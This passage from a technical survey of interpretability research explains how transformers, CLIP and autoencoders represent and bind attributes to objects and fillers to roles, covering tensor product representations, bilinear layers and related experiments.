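Variables can influence one another without requiring a joint code. In a second experiment, the symbols that earlier variables emitted affected how later variables changed, but the transformers still needed only 10 dimensions. Each token identifies all five symbols, so a model that has seen the tokens can update its probabilities for each variable separately.

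Noise breaks this separation. Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones, without marking which. A token that looks unlikely for one variable is more likely to be a random replacement, and so less informative about the other four. This links the model's uncertainty about one variable to its uncertainty about the rest.

A factored code cannot store dependencies between variables. Suppose two variables each have two equally likely states. If they always agree, the joint probabilities are 0.5, 0, 0 and 0.5, and if they are independent, all four are 0.25. The factored code is the same in both cases.

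At every noise level, the transformers' representations dropped to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. When up to 5% of tokens were random, they stayed close to the factored code. At 10% and above, they expanded into more dimensions later in training, which improved predictions. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias toward factoring, even when it makes predictions less accurate. The transformers may also learn the separate probabilities first simply because these improve predictions the most. And counting only the dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance could miss links between variables that account for little of the variance.

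### Attributes that add in CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder turns its input into a single vector, called an *embedding*. Training makes an image's embedding similar to its own caption's embedding and less similar to other captions' embeddings.

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, approximated the embedding of a caption such as "an image of a red car" by a sum:

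u(red, car) ≈ u₀ + u(red) + u(car)

Here u₀ is the average embedding over all combinations of attribute and object. The vector u(red) is the average embedding of all captions with *red*, minus u₀, and u(car) is defined the same way for *car*. The paper calls these vectors "ideal words" because they are not the embeddings of the actual words.

They also proved when the sum is exact. CLIP treats the dot product of a caption embedding with an image embedding v as the logarithm of a probability, up to a constant. Exponentials turn sums into products, so

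exp((u₀ + u(red) + u(car)) · v) = exp(u₀ · v) · exp(u(red) · v) · exp(u(car) · v)

The sum is therefore exact if and only if attribute and object are conditionally independent given the image, under the model. A blurry picture that could show either a ripe tomato or a rusty ball would violate this condition, because knowing the object would also determine the attribute.

To test the approximation, Trager and colleagues used CLIP to label images with an attribute and an object. The MIT-States dataset has 115 attributes and 245 objects, so the usual method compares each image with 28,175 caption embeddings. Ideal words reduce this to 360 vectors. The table shows how often each method got both the attribute and the object right.

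| Dataset | One caption per pair | Separate captions for attribute and object | Ideal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-States | 7.7% | 10.0% | 11.5% |
| UT Zappos (shoes) | 12.4% | 8.4% | 10.8% |

The sums did about as well as the full captions, but accuracy was low throughout, so this is only a rough test of how closely they match. Averaging also removes meaning specific to one combination. When the researchers gave an image generator the prompt "a photo of a green house", the word *house* influenced the meaning of *green*, but when they used the sum of ideal words instead, *green* referred only to the colour.

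Every label in these tests describes one object. An attribute and an object name need only separate subspaces, as the five hidden variables did.

### The red cube and the blue sphere

A scene with a red cube and a blue sphere contains two colours and two shapes. Separate subspaces for colour and shape are no longer enough, because the sum is the same for a scene with a blue cube and a red sphere. CLIP has only one embedding for the whole scene, so it can't distinguish the objects by storing them at different tokens.

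In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) had CLIP choose between the right caption for an image and one with the attributes swapped. CLIP chose correctly 56% of the time on CLEVR, a dataset of simple coloured shapes, and 50% to 51% of the time on two datasets of computer-generated animals, compared with 50% for guessing.

The embeddings might lack the pairings, or CLIP might fail to use them when it compares text with images. Linear probes trained separately on each encoder tested whether the embeddings contain the pairings. One probe predicted the colour of the cube, another the colour of the sphere, and so on. The probes were right 95% to 99% of the time on images and at least 99% on captions, so both encoders' embeddings encode which attribute belongs to which object.

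As a control, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise the attributes in a scene without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66% accuracy for images and 85% for text. On a pure sum of colour and shape vectors, a probe would pick the right one of the two colours only about half the time. The control encoders must therefore have kept some of the pairings, even though their training did not require it, which makes them a poor approximation of a true bag of words.

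Another experiment used images with many green spheres and red cubes. Half of the images also contained one red sphere. A linear probe on CLIP's image embeddings detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time, with up to 35 objects in the image. Koishigarina and colleagues count this as evidence of binding, but the probe could also succeed if the embedding were just a sum of color and shape vectors. The number of red objects minus the number of cubes is 1 if there is a red sphere and 0 otherwise, and a linear probe can compute that difference from such a sum.

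The best evidence that CLIP has the pairings but doesn't use them comes from changing only the comparison. The researchers kept both encoders fixed and multiplied the text embedding u by a matrix A before taking its dot product with the image embedding v:

score = v · (Au)

The researchers trained the matrix A with swapped captions as wrong answers, and accuracy rose to between 94% and 97% on the three datasets. If either embedding had lacked the pairings, no matrix could have restored them. The two encoders evidently record the pairings in different directions, so CLIP's ordinary dot product doesn't match them. The researchers suggest that CLIP can do well in training just by matching the concepts in a caption, so training doesn't push it to align the pairings.

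The matrix helped less on photographs. It raised accuracy from 62% to 74% on the part of the SugarCrepe benchmark that swaps words in captions. Retraining all of CLIP on swapped captions gave 75%, so the remaining errors are not due only to keeping the encoders fixed. The matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying images of single objects.

### A sum of whole objects

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, examined how CLIP stores the pairings and found that its embedding of a scene with two objects is roughly the sum of one vector for each object. They estimated the vector for *red cube* by averaging the embeddings of scenes that contain one. When they subtracted this vector from the embedding of a CLEVR scene and added the vector for a cube of another colour, the result was closest to the embedding of the intended scene almost every time.

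For caption embeddings, sums of object vectors accounted for 90% of the variance, and sums of separate attribute vectors accounted for 83%. Most of the embedding therefore fits a bag of attributes, but the information about which attributes belong to the same object is in the part that the attribute vectors don't account for. The table shows how often a probe still identified the objects after the researchers subtracted each kind of vector.

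| Subtracted from the embedding | Objects identified, captions | Objects identified, images |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 96% |
| Attribute vectors | 99% | 85% |
| Object vectors | 4% | 1% |

An object vector could be an atomic pair concept, or CLIP could compute it from the attributes by a rule. In a held-out pair test, Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's embedding of a scene from a list of its attributes, then tested them on scenes made only of objects left out of training. When training included more than 30% of the objects, the predicted embeddings had the right attributes over 80% of the time, but for images they had the right objects at most 20% of the time. Methods based on decision trees and a formula that multiplies attribute vectors did not solve the problem either.

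CLIP's object vectors therefore look close to atomic, though they may follow a rule that none of these methods could find. If they are atomic, the matrix A might not work for objects missing from its own training data. Koishigarina and colleagues say they tested binding but not generalisation to new combinations.

### Models that bind new objects

Uselis and colleagues also trained models like CLIP from scratch, mostly on lists of attributes instead of images. One encoder took a scene as input, and the other took a description of a single object or attribute. Each produced one vector, and the models compared the two by cosine similarity. The test scenes contained only objects that were absent from the training data.

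These models could learn to bind new objects if they saw enough other objects in training. With 400 possible objects, they needed to see about half. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough in most cases, but with 125,000, accuracy was below chance when they trained on 30% of the objects and almost perfect at 40%.

The researchers then fitted formulas to the scene embeddings of models that generalised. A sum of attribute vectors gave the right attributes but not the right objects. The formula that worked best adds a product of all four attributes to that sum:

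u(red) + u(cube) + u(blue) + u(sphere) + v₁(red) ∘ v₁(cube) ∘ v₂(blue) ∘ v₂(sphere)

where ∘ multiplies entry by entry, and v₁ and v₂ are vectors for attributes of the first and second object. Across about 500 models, those that generalised better also fitted this formula better.

The sum would fail even if its vectors could depend on an object's position, which the comparison allows only for the product. Let p be the scene's score for *red cube* minus its score for *red sphere*, where each score is the dot product of the scene vector with a fixed vector. Then p must be positive for a red cube and a blue sphere in either order, and negative for a red sphere and a blue cube in either order. If a scene vector is a sum of attribute vectors that depend on position, adding the scene vectors for the two orders gives the same total for both pairs of objects, since each attribute occurs once in first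 place and once in second. The two values of p must then also have the same total for both pairs, which is impossible because that total is positive for the first pair and negative for the second.

A sum of position-specific vectors records which object is red, but a dot product with one fixed vector for *red cube* can't detect that object in both positions. Models that match whole objects this way need object vectors that are not just sums of attribute vectors. Atomic vectors would meet this requirement, but they would not explain the models' success on new objects. That success suggests that the models combine attributes by a rule.

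The fitted formula multiplies the attributes of both objects together, so it is not a tensor product representation. A version that multiplied only the attributes of the same object also bound new objects, but less accurately, especially when there were many possible objects.

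## Networks and dictionaries built to multiply

The formula that best fitted Uselis and colleagues' scene embeddings contains a product, and so do the tensor product encoders that McCoy and colleagues fitted to language models. But these fits describe the vectors a network produces, not how it computes them. A layer that only applies fixed weights can't bind a filler to a role by multiplying them, because each of its outputs is a weighted sum of its inputs.

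Standard transformers multiply in two places. Attention multiplies hidden states together to score pairs of tokens, then multiplies the information it copies by those scores. The feed-forward layers of many current language models also multiply two transformed copies of the same hidden state, entry by entry.

### Attention as an outer-product memory

Besides the queries and keys whose dot products score pairs of tokens, an attention head computes a *value* for each token, which is the vector that other tokens can copy. A function called *softmax* turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values. *Linear attention* drops the softmax or replaces it with something simpler. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, show that without the softmax the output for a query q is

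y = Σ vⱼ(kⱼ · q) = (Σ vⱼ ⊗ kⱼ) q

The sum in brackets is a tensor product representation, with the values as fillers and the keys as roles. Multiplying it by the query is Smolensky's unbinding operation. A linear transformer can therefore keep one fixed-size matrix and add an outer product to it at each token, instead of storing a growing list of keys and values.

Suppose the text gives the countries of Alice and Bob. Let their keys be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the values be (2, 1) for France and (1, 3) for Peru. The memory is

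France ⊗ Alice + Peru ⊗ Bob = [[2, 1], [1, 3]]

and the query (0, 1) returns (1, 3), which is Peru. If Bob's key were (0.6, 0.8) instead, querying with it would return (2.2, 3.6), or Peru plus 0.6 times France. This is the crosstalk that Smolensky analysed, and it becomes unavoidable once the table holds more items than a key has entries.

Adding outer products also makes facts hard to change. If Bob moves to France, adding France ⊗ Bob to the original table makes Bob's query return France plus Peru. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber's improved rule first retrieves the old value v̄ and then adds

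β(v − v̄) ⊗ k

where the network chooses β, between 0 and 1. With β = 1, Bob's query returns France alone. This is constituent surgery again, but here the network performs the edit itself.

*Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) traces the outer-product update to a 1991 proposal in which one network programs the weights of another. Compressing earlier tokens into matrices can still weaken retrieval. *Bilateral Log-Linear Attention* (2026) compares a standard transformer with Mamba-2 and log-linear attention, which both compress tokens this way. At roughly 370 million parameters, all three averaged between 41.3% and 41.8% on six general language tests, but on retrieval tests the transformer averaged 32.1% and log-linear attention 21.6%.

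Linear attention stores its outer products in the memory table, though, and the hidden state receives only y, the value or mixture of values that the query retrieved. This mechanism alone therefore doesn't explain why McCoy and colleagues found role-filler pairs in the hidden states at full stops.

### The TP-Transformer

Several attention heads together can put a tensor product representation into a hidden state. Each head multiplies what it copies by its own matrix, and the layer adds the results. If a head with matrix A attends to the subject, "cats", and a head with matrix B attends to the object, "dogs", the sum is A·cats + B·dogs. This is Wattenberg and Viégas's position-matrix scheme, with heads as roles.

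Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing the Transformer with Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, replaced these fixed labels with learned vectors. In their *TP-Transformer*, each head computes a role vector r from the current hidden state, alongside its query, key and value. It multiplies the retrieved value v̄ by r entry by entry, and the layer adds up the heads:

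output = Σ W(v̄ ∘ r) + b

where each head has its own W and b. They would have preferred the full tensor product, but it needed too much computing power at the vector sizes the task required.

Their argument for role vectors uses the expression (a/b)/(c/d). Suppose the hidden state at *a* copies from *b* through a single head, and the state at *c* copies from *d* through the same head. With M for the head's matrix and letters for their vectors, the two states become a + Mb and c + Md. If a third hidden state then combines them equally, it receives a multiple of

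a + c + Mb + Md

It would receive the same vector for (a/d)/(c/b). Role vectors prevent this by turning Mb into M(b ∘ r_a) and Md into M(d ∘ r_c), where r_a and r_c come from the states at *a* and *c*. Schlag and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary transformer could also avoid the problem by using other heads or the non-linear layers between attention layers.

They trained both designs on the Mathematics Dataset, which has 56 types of problem, from arithmetic to calculus, written out as characters. Its interpolation tests resemble the training problems, while its extrapolation tests go beyond them.

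| Model | Weights | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 44.2 million | 79.5% | 53.3% |
| TP-Transformer | 49.1 million | 81.9% | 54.7% |
| TP-Transformer B | 43.0 million | 80.5% | 52.0% |
| TP-Transformer C | 30.0 million | 79.0% | 54.7% |

The full model set a record for the dataset, but it was larger than the baseline. At a similar size, version B gained one point on interpolation and lost more than one on extrapolation. Version C is better evidence for the design because it nearly matched the baseline on interpolation and beat it on extrapolation with about a third fewer weights. These differences are small given that the table reports only one figure per model. *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems* (2021) reports a much larger gap on mixed arithmetic, 83% against 61%, but its TP-Transformer had trained for 1.7 million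 steps and its standard transformer for 700,000.

Schlag and colleagues also grouped the role vectors from one randomly chosen head into 20 clusters. Nobody had labelled the roles, but they partly reflected mathematical structure. Digits in numerators and denominators fell into different clusters. When one fraction was divided by another, the head treated the second fraction's denominator as a numerator, which is where it ends up when the division is simplified.

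McCoy and colleagues later found that a tensor product describes the representations learned by ordinary transformers well, even though those models have no special role vector, which weakens the case for having one.

### A transformer constructed to process symbols

Researchers can also choose a transformer's states by hand and study what it could compute with them. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) do this for *in-context learning*, in which a model learns a task from its prompt without any change to its weights. Their case study is templatic generation, where the model must produce text that follows a template.

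They construct a transformer that uses only discrete attention, and map the symbolic states of an abstract machine to the vectors in the transformer's cells. They also argue that their framework is Turing-universal, meaning it could in principle carry out any computation a computer can.

The construction answers the old objection that such networks cannot manipulate symbols at all, but it doesn't show that training would produce such a network. Similarly, RESCAL can represent any set of facts in a knowledge graph but may never learn the right set. Researchers would have to examine a trained language model to find out whether it works like the constructed one.

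### Bilinear layers

A *gated linear unit* transforms its input x with two matrices, W and V, applies a non-linear function to one of the results, and multiplies the two entry by entry. A *bilinear layer* leaves out the non-linear function:

g(x) = (Wx) ∘ (Vx)

A further matrix then mixes the entries of g(x) to give the layer's output.

Such a layer can bind a filler to a role by computing their outer product. Suppose a hidden state holds the filler in its first two entries and the role in its last two. For *a* = (1, 2) in role r₁ = (1, 0), the state is x = (1, 2, 1, 0). If W copies the filler into (1, 1, 2, 2) and V copies the role into (1, 0, 1, 0), the elementwise product of these two vectors is (1, 0, 2, 0), which is the outer product [[1, 0], [2, 0]] written as a list. At another token, the layer can do the same for *b* = (3, 1) in role r₂ = (1, 1). If attention then adds the two results,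 the sum is [[4, 3], [3, 1]], the table T from the worked example of Smolensky's formalism.

The order of the steps matters. If the network first adds the two hidden states and then multiplies, it gets

(a + b) ⊗ (r₁ + r₂) = [[8, 4], [6, 3]]

which is the same when *a* and *b* swap roles. To preserve the pairs, the network has to multiply while each pair is still in a separate hidden state, and add afterwards. A transformer with gated layers has the parts to do this at least approximately, but the example doesn't show that trained ones do.

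Bilinear layers are also easier to analyse than other non-linear layers. If w and v are matching rows of W and V, the corresponding entry of g(x) is

(w · x)(v · x) = xᵀ(w vᵀ)x

This is a *quadratic form*, a weighted sum of products of pairs of input entries. A weighted sum of quadratic forms is another quadratic form, so any output direction has a single matrix Q and the value xᵀQx. Because x appears on both sides, only the symmetric part of Q matters, and a symmetric matrix splits into perpendicular *eigenvectors* eᵢ with weights λᵢ, its *eigenvalues*:

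xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ(eᵢ · x)²

For example, the product of two inputs, x₁x₂, equals (x₁ + x₂)²/4 − (x₁ − x₂)²/4. The sum of the inputs corresponds to an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue, and their difference to one with a negative eigenvalue. If only one input is active, the two squares cancel and the output is 0. If both are 1, the output is 1, as in a logical "and".

*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) used this decomposition to interpret networks from their weights, without running them on data. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large. The leading eigenvectors for the digit 5 detected its top stroke at different positions, then its lower part. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by just 0.01%. The leading eigenvectors were also similar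 between training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9.

Their most detailed example from language is a circuit in a six-layer transformer trained on children's stories. One output feature responds to words like *not* and makes positive words such as *good* more likely. Its largest interactions pair a feature for negation with a feature that promotes negative words. Neither feature has much effect alone, and the two main eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, nearly cancel, much as in the x₁x₂ example. These two eigenvectors alone predict the output feature's activity with a correlation of 0.66. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this circuit by hand, but in three language models, a two-eigenvector approximation had a correlation above 0.75 with most output features when those features were active.

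The negation circuit multiplies but doesn't need roles. A negation and a sentiment are different kinds of thing, so the network only has to detect that both are present.

### Transformers made only of products

Replacing the feed-forward layers still leaves the softmax in attention. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, describe a transformer without either kind of non-linearity. Its attention multiplies two sets of query-key scores together instead of applying a softmax. Each score is a product of two hidden states, so two scores and a value multiply five, and an attention layer is a polynomial of degree 5 in its inputs. A bilinear layer has degree 2, so one of each gives degree 10, and two such pairs give degree 100.

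A single tensor can represent the whole network, but it would be far too large to write out. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between two networks' tensors layer by layer, without building either tensor. This measure needs no test data, so it can help find hidden behaviour. They trained a classifier of house-number photographs to label any image with a small black diamond as a 9. The tensor comparison detected this change and located it in the output for 9, while comparisons of outputs on clean images missed it.

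There is still little evidence on how much such a design hurts performance. Pearce and colleagues found that bilinear feed-forward layers reached the same loss for the same training time, and slightly higher loss for the same amount of data. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say that fully bilinear transformers perform comparably to standard ones on language tasks, but they cite earlier work for this, and their own language model has only two layers. Neither result shows how much performance would be lost at the scale of current commercial models.

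*TensorLens* (2026) leaves the standard transformer unchanged and writes its whole computation as a tensor indexed by input token, input coordinate, output token and output coordinate. This tensor is different for every input, so it doesn't make the transformer a polynomial. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) ranks interpretability among the least developed uses of tensor methods.

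### Dictionaries with product terms

Most researchers want to understand models that already exist, and a common tool for this is the *sparse autoencoder*. It learns a large dictionary of feature vectors and approximates each hidden state as a weighted sum of a few of them:

x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the vector for feature i, and zᵢ is its activity, which is zero for most features. The formula assumes that features combine by addition, so a dictionary with features for *star* and *coffee* needs another feature for *Starbucks*, unless the two vectors happen to add up to the vector for *Starbucks*.

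Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, added products of activities to the decoder:

x̂ = b + Az + λ₂B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z)

The columns of A are the ordinary feature vectors. B has a vector for each pair of features, scaled in the sum by zᵢzⱼ, and Γ does the same for triples. With 16,384 features there are about 134 million pairs, too many to learn a separate vector for each. PolySAE instead gives each feature a short vector uᵢ and computes a pair's vector as C(uᵢ ∘ uⱼ), where all pairs share the matrix C. For GPT-2 Small, the pair and triple terms add about 3% to the number of parameters.

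Koromilas and colleagues compared PolySAE with three kinds of sparse autoencoder on four language models. The products did not improve reconstruction, and the error was slightly higher in seven of the twelve comparisons. But PolySAE's single most informative feature was better at predicting a text's topic, language or sentiment. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 8 points higher on average. The gain was about 12 points on GPT-2 Small but only 3 on Gemma-2-2B, the largest model.

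Part of the gain comes from concentrating information in one feature. When the classifiers could use five features, the average advantage fell to about 5.5 points, and one ordinary autoencoder for Gemma scored 7 points higher than its PolySAE counterpart. The classifiers took as input only the activities z, which PolySAE computes with an ordinary linear encoder. Training with products therefore changed which features the encoder learned, but the scores don't measure what the products represent.

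### Binding or co-occurrence

Koromilas and colleagues present PolySAE's product terms as a form of Smolensky's binding. As evidence that the terms capture more than co-occurrence, they report that the strength of a pair's interaction had almost no correlation (0.06) with how often its features were active together. For the covariance of features in an ordinary autoencoder, the correlation was 0.82. But a pair's term is still non-zero only when both features are active, so in any one hidden state it detects their co-occurrence.

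The algebra also suggests that PolySAE's products do not bind features to roles. If the features for *cats*, *dogs*, *subject* and *object* are all active, PolySAE adds terms for both animals paired with both roles, whichever animal is chasing the other. A tensor product representation adds only the pairs that belong together. PolySAE makes the same mistake of adding first and multiplying afterwards, and its three-way products do not help because they depend on the same feature activities. The decoder could distinguish which animal is chasing only if the encoder already had different features for cats-as-subject and cats-as-object, and then the products would not be doing the binding.

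The pair terms are better suited to a combination like *Starbucks*, where the two parts form a new concept and their order doesn't matter. When Koromilas and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rate 70,000 pairs with non-negligible interactions, 12% scored above 0.9 for matching the concept that the two features would suggest together. They also steered GPT-2 towards combined concepts, such as the Keystone pipeline from *Canada* and *oil*, by adding the two ordinary feature vectors, dᵢ + dⱼ. PolySAE's vectors worked better than an ordinary autoencoder's for 21 of 27 concepts, but this experiment didn't test the product terms because the steering didn't use them.

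*Bilinear autoencoders* multiply the entries of the hidden state instead of the activities of features. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, trained them to reconstruct x ⊗ x, the table of all products of the hidden state's entries with one another. Each feature has a matrix Wᵢ and the activity

zᵢ = xᵀWᵢx

and the decoder approximates x ⊗ x by the sum Σ zᵢWᵢ. One such feature can respond to a whole curved region. For example, x₁² + x₂² has the same value everywhere on a circle around the origin, which no single direction can match. The price is that x and −x have the same table, so the features cannot tell a hidden state from its opposite.

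Dooms and colleagues compared three versions on the 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5. The first allows one squared direction per feature, the second a sparse mixture of squared directions, and the third any mixture. Reconstruction improved at each step, though some improvement was expected because each version includes the previous one as a special case. In the second version, most features needed at most five dimensions. One feature placed the word *drug* among addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol, and another separated uses of *in* before a time from uses before a place.

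Individual features agreed by only 15% to 50% between autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty, although the spaces the features covered agreed by more than 90% when the penalties were similar. Dooms and colleagues have not yet tested how removing features changes the model's behaviour, so the features may describe the shape of the hidden states without matching anything the model uses.

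The work introducing these autoencoders describes them as detecting patterns of co-occurrence. The table x ⊗ x contains no information that is not already in x, so if it records who chased whom, the model had already bound each participant to its role before the autoencoder multiplied anything.

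## Is a tensor product code still a linear representation?

A tensor product representation multiplies each word's vector by the vector for its role, then adds the products. Because the products are added, the representation satisfies the linear representation hypothesis if a concept is a word in a role, but it violates the hypothesis if a concept is a word regardless of role.

### One vector for each pair

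In the worked example of Smolensky's formalism, a = (1, 2) fills role r₁ = (1, 0) and b = (3, 1) fills role r₂ = (1, 1). Written out row by row as lists, the two tables are

a in r₁: (1, 0, 2, 0)

b in r₂: (3, 3, 1, 1)

and the code for both is their sum, (4, 3, 3, 1). Each list is a concept vector in the sense of the linear representation hypothesis, provided that the concept is the whole pair.

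The same is true after the transformation that turns the table into a hidden state. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and then adding, so

W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) = Σ W(fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ)

If we write e(f, r) for W(f ⊗ r), the hidden state is a constant plus Σ e(fᵢ, rᵢ). Apart from the constant, this is the formula h = Σ e(c), with the pairs (fᵢ, rᵢ) as the concepts.

Unbinding is linear too. The dual vector for r₁ is (1, −1), so linear probes with weights (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), applied to (4, 3, 3, 1), give 1 and 2, the entries of a. Analogies based on vector offsets also work, because replacing a with c in role r₁ changes the hidden state by W((c − a) ⊗ r₁), whatever fills the other roles. Steering relies on the same fact. Probes, analogies and steering should therefore succeed on a network that stores tensor products, so their success is not evidence against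 such a code.

When W compresses a large table into a small hidden state, exact probing is still guaranteed to be possible if the pair vectors e(f, r) stay linearly independent. A code that marks position only by the size of a vector, like the one in small GRUs, does not meet this condition.

On this account *cats* has one vector as a subject and another as an object, with no direction of its own. A probe can still detect *cats* in either role. Let *subject* be (1, 1) and *object* be (1, −1). Then

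cats ⊗ subject + dogs ⊗ object

has cats + dogs in its first column and cats − dogs in its second. The first column is a bag of words, which stays the same when the animals swap roles. Only the second column records who chases whom.

### What the pairs have in common

A tensor product is more restrictive than the additive formula, which allows any vector for any pair, because one rule must generate all of its pair vectors from a smaller set of parts.

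McCoy and colleagues used 300 words in their lists of nouns. The lists have three to five items, so counting positions from both ends gives 3 + 4 + 5 = 12 roles. An atomic code needs 300 × 12 = 3,600 unrelated vectors, while a tensor product code needs 300 filler vectors, 12 role vectors and the map W, which all pairs share.

Comparing 3,600 with 312 overstates the saving, because W can be very large. Suppose the hidden state has 2,880 numbers, as in GPT-OSS. The atomic code then takes about 10.4 million numbers. With fillers of length 100 and roles of length 12, W has 2,880 × 1,200 entries, and the tensor product code takes about 3.5 million numbers, which is a third of the atomic total rather than a twelfth. With fillers of length 300, W has 3,600 columns, one for each pair, and there is no saving.

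Each new noun adds 12 × 2,880 = 34,560 numbers to the atomic code but only 100 to the tensor product code, because the same 100 numbers determine the noun's vector in all 12 positions.

Sharing filler vectors across roles also constrains the vectors for filler-role pairs. Suppose the filler vector for *judge* is the average of those for *lawyer* and *mayor*. Then judge-as-subject must be the average of lawyer-as-subject and mayor-as-subject, and the same must hold for objects and every other role. If each pair were atomic, with its own independent vector, the relation could hold in one role and fail in another.

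### Four methods from one fit

Zhang and McCoy argue that tensor products explain why several methods for interpreting networks work. They fit one tensor product encoder to a network and use the encoder's vectors to construct analogies, linear probes, a sparse autoencoder and *activation patches*, which replace a hidden state in one run of a model with one from another run.

Besides the recurrent networks that copy and reverse sequences, Zhang and McCoy studied six models on sentences such as *the actor will see the chef*. The 29,645 sentences combine 77 occupations, as subjects and as objects, with five verbs. Three of the models produce one vector for a whole text, and for the other three, which are language models, they used the final layer's hidden state at the full stop.

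The encoder captured 90% to 94% of the variance in the embedding models' vectors, but only 64% to 74% in the language models' vectors. Zhang and McCoy suggest that the fit is worse for language models because nothing in their training specifically makes the full stop summarise a sentence.

The unexplained variance is a problem for both accounts. The sentences differ in only three words, so all variation in the hidden state depends on those words. The encoder is large enough to give each of the 159 pairs of word and role its own vector. If training found the best vectors, the remaining 26% to 36% must depend on combinations of words, such as a particular subject with a particular object, which no sum of pair vectors can capture. However, R² gives most weight to the dimensions that vary most, and these may not be the ones that matter. McCoy and colleagues put all dimensions of their full-stop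 vectors on the same scale before decoding them, so that a few dimensions wouldn't dominate.

**Analogies.** Start with the vector for *the doctor will see the patient*. Subtract *the doctor will help the student* and add *the lawyer will help the student*. The result should be close to *the lawyer will see the patient*. In a tensor product code, everything the second and third sentences share cancels, which leaves

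W((lawyer − doctor) ⊗ subject)

Zhang and McCoy computed this difference from the encoder and added it to the first sentence's real vector. The constructed analogies did at least as well as the ordinary ones and needed one run of the model instead of three. The test was stricter than many word-analogy tests because the input sentences stayed among the candidate answers.

In ModernBERT, one of the embedding models, the offsets for the same change of subject had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 with one another and 0.94 with the encoder's prediction. If each offset is a common vector plus independent noise, its cosine with the common vector should be √0.89, or about 0.94. So the encoder predicts the offsets about as well as their average would.

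**Probes.** To build a probe for role j, Zhang and McCoy approximately undo W, unbind with the dual vector uⱼ, and compare the result with every filler. All three steps are linear, so they combine into one matrix:

W_probe = F(uⱼᵀ ⊗ I)W⁺

Here W⁺ is an approximate inverse of W, I is the identity matrix, and the rows of F are the filler vectors. In the worked example, unbinding r₁ returns (1, 2). Its dot products with a and b are both 5, because b is longer. Scaling the fillers to length 1 changes the dot products to about 2.24 for a and 1.58 for b.

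Inverting W is the difficult step because, for the recurrent networks, the table has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, while the hidden state of the GRUs and ungated networks has only 256. Zhang and McCoy damp the inverse to keep small errors from growing, and choose the amount of damping using 128 hidden states whose contents they know. They say they have no principled explanation for why this works, but part of the reason may be that 20 symbols in six positions form only 120 pairs, so the tables that occur span far fewer than 4,096 dimensions.

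The constructed probes were usually somewhat worse than trained ones. Across the recurrent networks, they scored lower in 26 of 36 comparisons, by up to 13.5 points, and higher in four. For EmbeddingGemma, another embedding model, they scored within 0.2 points of the trained probes for subjects, verbs and objects. For ModernBERT, they scored 89.6% on subjects, compared with 99.3% for the trained probes, and 91.5% on objects, compared with 96.5%.

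**Sparse autoencoders.** Zhang and McCoy gave the constructed autoencoder one feature for each of the 159 pairs. Each feature's weights are the row for the pair's word in the matching probe, so the encoder is the three probes stacked together, with negative scores set to zero. They compared it with an autoencoder of the same size trained with labels for the pairs. *Quality* is the chance that a feature is more active on a random sentence containing its pair than on a random sentence without it.

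| Model | R² of encoder, from words alone | R² of trained autoencoder | R² of constructed autoencoder | Quality, trained | Quality, constructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT | 0.940 | 0.968 | 0.929 | 99.99% | 99.77% |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.916 | 0.987 | 0.968 | 97.26% | 99.98% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.900 | 0.965 | 0.916 | 99.40% | 99.53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.705 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 99.78% | 94.92% |
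| OLMo-2-13B | 0.644 | 0.989 | 0.982 | 99.85% | 99.32% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.742 | 0.991 | 0.985 | 99.45% | 99.92% |

They also trained autoencoders without labels, and the learned features scored between 73% and 98% on quality. The comparison favours the constructed version because its encoder is given the role of each word.

For language models, the constructed autoencoder reconstructs the hidden state far better than the encoder it comes from, but it receives that hidden state as input, while the encoder receives only the words. Without the step that removes negative scores, the autoencoder would project the hidden state onto at most 159 dimensions. Its R² of 0.982 for OLMo-2-13B therefore suggests that the hidden states lie close to a space with that few dimensions, not that a sum of fixed pair vectors describes them well.

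### Patches that start from a real hidden state

For the fourth method, the three language models had to complete prompts like this one:

*the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the*

A standard patch copies the hidden state at one token and layer from this prompt into the same place in a prompt about an actor. The *restoration score* measures how far the model's behaviour moves towards the behaviour on the first prompt. Zhang and McCoy built a similar exchange from the encoder by changing the subject in a real hidden state:

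h(actor) ≈ h(linguist) − W((linguist − actor) ⊗ subject)

They did this for 14 tokens in every layer. In all three models, the scores from constructed and standard patches had a correlation of at least 0.9998 and an average difference of at most 0.00135.

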